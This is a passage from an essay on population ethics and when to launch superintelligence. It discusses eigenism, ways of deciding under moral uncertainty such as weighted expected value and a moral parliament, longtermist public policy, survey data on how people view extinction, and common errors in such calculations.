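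To show how his view avoids replacement, Hendrycks imagines a billion humans with deeply fulfilled lives and a hundred trillion AI systems with lives barely worth living. Suppose that each human has a well-being of 10, each AI system has a well-being of 1, and the two groups share only a language, which makes up 1% of the human community's identity. Before the AI systems arrive, the language contributes 1% of 10, or 0.1, to the community's total. Afterwards, its speakers have an average well-being of about 1, so it contributes only about 0.01. Adding the AI systems therefore lowers the total, however many there are.

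But the same arithmetic applies to humans. If a migrant with a good but slightly below-average life learns the language, the contribution from that language falls too. Unless the migrant has other connections to the community, the arrival is a loss under eigenism. For widely shared traits, eigenism works like the average view and has some of the same strange results. Connection also fades over time, so people living ten thousand years from now might count for very little, perhaps less than AI systems that had learned from our records.

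*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* raises the further objection that eigenism might seem to justify favouring people of one's own sex, race or nation if one feels closer to them. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but one contributor points to a table in Hendrycks's paper that appears to give the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Someone can object to humanity's replacement without accepting such a weighting, because the people the AI would kill have a claim against it however closely they are connected to us.

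Hendrycks's city example is more persuasive than his general theory. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intensely than any human. Most people would see this as a betrayal, because a mayor has special duties to the people of Chicago. An authority that acts for all living people could likewise refuse to hand their world to AI systems that don't yet exist. Ignoring AI systems that already existed and could suffer would be harder to justify.

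Hendrycks recommends that any AI systems that join society do so gradually. They should first take on particular roles, build a shared history with people and form lasting relationships, and should have little autonomy until then. This advice doesn't depend on eigenism. People can give AI systems more freedom later if they turn out to deserve it, but may be unable to take it back once the systems are more powerful than people.

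## Reaching one decision when moral views conflict

If a successful launch of superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, someone who counts only people alive today should launch now, while someone who holds the total view should probably wait. An authority that finds both views plausible still has to pick a date, and it can't learn from safety tests which people count. Suppose the authority is 90% confident that only people alive today count and 10% confident in the total view.

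### Acting on the likeliest view

The authority could act on the view it finds most plausible and launch now. This is easy because it doesn't require comparing what is at stake on different views, but ignoring the stakes can be reckless. A driver who is 90% sure that a shape on the road is an empty coat still brakes, because braking causes only a short delay and a mistake could kill someone.

The answer also depends on how finely the authority divides its views. People who count only the living disagree about other things, such as whether the old or the young should have priority. If the authority split its 90% confidence in their view equally among ten versions, each would get 9%, and the total view would become the most likely at 10%. The authority would then wait, even though its moral beliefs hadn't changed.

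### Weighting each view by confidence

Another method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The authority works out how much better or worse waiting is on each view, multiplies each result by its confidence in that view, and adds them up. With the actual number of deaths, waiting costs living people about 130 billion years of life, which counts as a loss on both views. On the total view, waiting also brings later people an expected gain *G*, equal to 2% of all the years they would live after a successful launch. The weighted value of waiting is

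0.9 × (−130 billion) + 0.1 × (*G* − 130 billion) = 0.1 × *G* − 130 billion

The table assumes that later people live for 70 years each.

| Later lives after a successful launch | Expected gain to later people (*G*) | Weighted value of waiting | Confidence in the total view at which waiting breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 billion | 130 billion years | −117 billion years | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion years | +10 billion years | 9.3% |
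| 100 trillion | 140 trillion years | +14 trillion years | 0.09% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ years | +1.4 × 10²³ years | About 1 in 11 trillion |

With 1 trillion later lives, waiting is only slightly better than launching now, and launching would be better if the authority's confidence in the total view fell from 10% to 9%. Nobody can measure their own moral confidence that precisely. With 10²⁴ later lives, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, launching now would be better only if the authority were almost perfectly certain that the total view is false.

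Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this pattern is general. The more lives a decision affects, the more strongly this approach sides with the total view and critical-level views, even for someone who has little confidence in them. The approach can even favour extinction if later lives would fall below the critical level.

The sum also assumes that a year of life has the same weight on both views. Although both measure the outcome in years, neither determines how a year on one compares with a year on the other. Someone who counts only the living might think that each of their years matters far more than it does on the total view, where they are a tiny part of everyone who counts. With 100 trillion later lives, launching now would have the higher sum if a year counted for less than about 1/120 as much on the total view as on the view that counts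 only the living.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, a method for theories that share no scale. It rescales the theories so that their values vary equally widely across the options. When the only options are launching and waiting, the gap between them becomes equally large on both views, so 90% confidence always outweighs 10%. This stops large numbers from dominating the decision, but only because they no longer affect it, and the authority would launch now whether it expected 100 billion later lives or 10²⁴.

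### Bargaining between views

Bostrom (2009) proposed a compromise he worked out with Toby Ord. We imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be correct. The delegates then negotiate and vote. Bostrom called this a metaphor rather than an exact method.

If 90 of the 100 delegates speak for people alive today and a simple majority decides, the other ten have nothing to bargain with, and the parliament votes to launch now. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a version that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The ten delegates can then trade their 10% chance of a five-year wait for something that both sides prefer to the lottery.

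Suppose that safety research makes its fastest progress at the start, so that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 10% to 9.4%.

| Option | Risk of extinction | Expected years of life for people alive today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 |
| Pause for one year | 9.4% | 1,259.8 |
| Wait five years | 8% | 1,244 |
| Lottery: 90% chance of launching now, 10% chance of waiting five years | 9.8% | 1,258.4 |

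The pause gives living people an average of over a year more life than the lottery does, and it improves humanity's odds of survival three times as much. Both groups of delegates should therefore vote for it.

The bargain depends on the 9.4% figure, which is invented. If research lowered the risk by a steady 0.4 percentage points a year, the best bargain would be a pause of about six months, worth roughly the same to each side as the lottery. The result also depends on the voting rules. If a launch needed 95 votes, the ten delegates could block it, perhaps for several years. Nobody has established which rules are right, so the method partly replaces a dispute about morality with one about procedure. Still, under proportional chances voting, a view with 10% of the delegates can't determine the outcome just because the future might be enormous.

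Delegates could also trade across decisions. The ten might give up the pause in exchange for refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. The refuges would do little for most people alive today, but would also cost them little.

### Private convictions and public policy

A donor can use any of these methods with her own money, or divide it between causes in proportion to her confidence in each view. An official who decides for everyone has less freedom. If a minister is 10% confident in the total view and a citizen rejects it completely, the minister's private confidence hardly justifies taking 16 years of expected life from the citizen.

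Shulman and Thornley raise a similar objection to what they call a strong longtermist policy, which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. A government might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that carried even a slight danger, or build underground colonies whose residents could never rejoin the outside world. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley expect the government would lose most citizens' support.

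One proposal is for governments to fund every measure that passes a cost-benefit test, and then spend whatever more citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. American officials already count some moral commitments this way. When the Justice Department assessed rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

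Shulman and Thornley argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because it would fund the most effective measures and further measures would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer laboratory research that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut this risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a detection network had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research would cut the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

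This is plausible for pandemics but less so for the date of an AI launch. A five-year delay could fail a cost-benefit test for people alive today and still be one of the most effective ways to reduce existential risk, so the two policies might differ most on the decisions with the highest stakes.

Toby Ord argues that longtermism doesn't ask too much. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live without demanding vast sacrifices, just as someone can believe that people matter equally wherever they were born without demanding them. A longtermist can accept limits on what governments may force people to give up, and can respect moral disagreement. Ord also thinks many other moral views treat extinction as especially bad, for example because it would break a partnership between generations. His own proposals are modest. He suggested raising world spending on existential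 risks at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and possibly aiming for 1% of world output in the long term.

Shulman and Thornley answered that they were criticising only the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the huge number of good lives that extinction would prevent. They agreed that other arguments don't lead to extreme sacrifices. But a government can use cost-benefit analysis, and not those arguments, to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding.

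Ord is right that one can be a longtermist without favouring extreme policies, but a finance ministry still needs a cut-off. The weakness of Shulman and Thornley's cut-off is that it depends on what voters happen to care about. In the invented decision, the answer depends on whether people would give up about 16 years of a very long life to improve humanity's odds of survival, which is partly a psychological question.

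### What people think about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced his two wars with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Of these participants, only 23% said the difference between 80% and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Schubert and colleagues interpret that choice as finding extinction uniquely bad.

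They gave other participants different versions of the question and repeated the study with 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
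| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder was one-sided, because it pointed out that extinction would end humanity's future without asking people to consider the billions of deaths in either catastrophe. Both the 23% and the 50% may therefore reflect sincere answers, and a government that relied on such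 surveys would have to decide which question was fair.

The priorities people report also depend on how they are asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 participants. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent said 11% of global income should go to reducing it, eleven times Ord's long-term target. If people meant this, voters would accept far more spending than Shulman and Thornley expect. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

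The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority. Among the 143 Chinese participants, the corresponding figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments:

- In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the chance of extinction they required for top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did.
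- In the second, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This changed neither the required chance nor their priorities, although it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be fairly fixed. But the control group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards ordinary issues in the second, so something other than the training seems to affect the answers. The experiments do suggest that longtermists won't persuade many voters just by explaining the arithmetic.

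Other studies find considerable concern for the future. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people preferred a humanity that lasts 300,000 years, with a million people alive at a time, to a shorter-lived one. This suggests that they value humanity's continuation as well as the well-being of the people in it. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked about 500 Americans how many generations ahead their moral concern reached, up to 50. On average, it reached 28 generations, or 700 years, and participants thought governments should consider 16. Another 500 guessed how their fellow citizens would answer, and their average guesses were 21 and 13.

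People's views vary widely around these averages, and nobody had to say what they would give up. Appeals to our responsibility for future generations can also widen people's concern, as Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found in three studies with 8,775 participants and a replication in five countries. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about twelve principles of fairness between generations, because they think earlier research relied too heavily on Western philosophy.

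Recent polls on AI cover a question closer to the launch decision. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 82% of 1,007 likely American voters thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Given a choice, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its question about smarter-than-human AI didn't mention any benefits people would lose by waiting.

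The poll also casts doubt on the prediction that people with fewer years left to live will be keener to launch AI early. Old people would gain most from an early launch, yet 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Perhaps older voters don't expect AI to lengthen their lives, or they care more about other things.

Concern doesn't always affect how people vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. An authority could reasonably take the polls as support for caution, but not as agreement to give up 16 years of life.

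### Errors to check for

Whatever method an authority uses, four mistakes can change its answer without anyone noticing.

1. The calculation counts the same people twice. A sign of this is that the total grows when the analyst lists part of a group separately. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the $517 billion benefit to Americans already alive is part of the $646 billion total, so adding the two would be wrong. Altruism can cause a subtler version of the error. If we count what people would pay for benefits to their neighbours, we should also count their concern about what their neighbours have to pay. Shulman and Thornley point out that this doesn't affect goods such as refuges, because future people don't pay for them.

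2. The calculation mixes personal and social discount rates. Look for one rate on living people's later years and another on later people's lives, with no reason for the difference. In the invented decision, living people lose 130 billion undiscounted years by waiting, while later people with 70-year lives gain only 3 billion years at a 3% discount rate. That comparison strongly favours launching now, but if we apply 3% to both groups, living people lose almost nothing and waiting wins. The timing of the danger also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* shows why: *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that people should give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction, and that the discount rate affects this much less than it affects the value of preventing extinction a century from now.

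3. The calculation treats extinction and disempowerment alike. This often happens when someone takes a probability from a survey that asked about both and multiplies it by the world's population. The AI researchers' median of 5% would give 410 million expected deaths. If half of that 5% were disempowerment that everyone survived, the correct figure would be 205 million, and the harm to survivors and their descendants would need a separate estimate.

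4. The calculation hides whose interests it leaves out. Be suspicious of a result that is "optimal" or good for "humanity" when nobody has listed the people it covers. The remedy is to repeat the calculation for each group. In the invented decision, launching now is better for the average living person, but waiting is better for most people under fifty and for children born after a successful launch, if their existence counts as a benefit. An analyst who has no estimate for animals or AI systems should write "unknown" beside them, because leaving them out amounts to giving them a value of zero.
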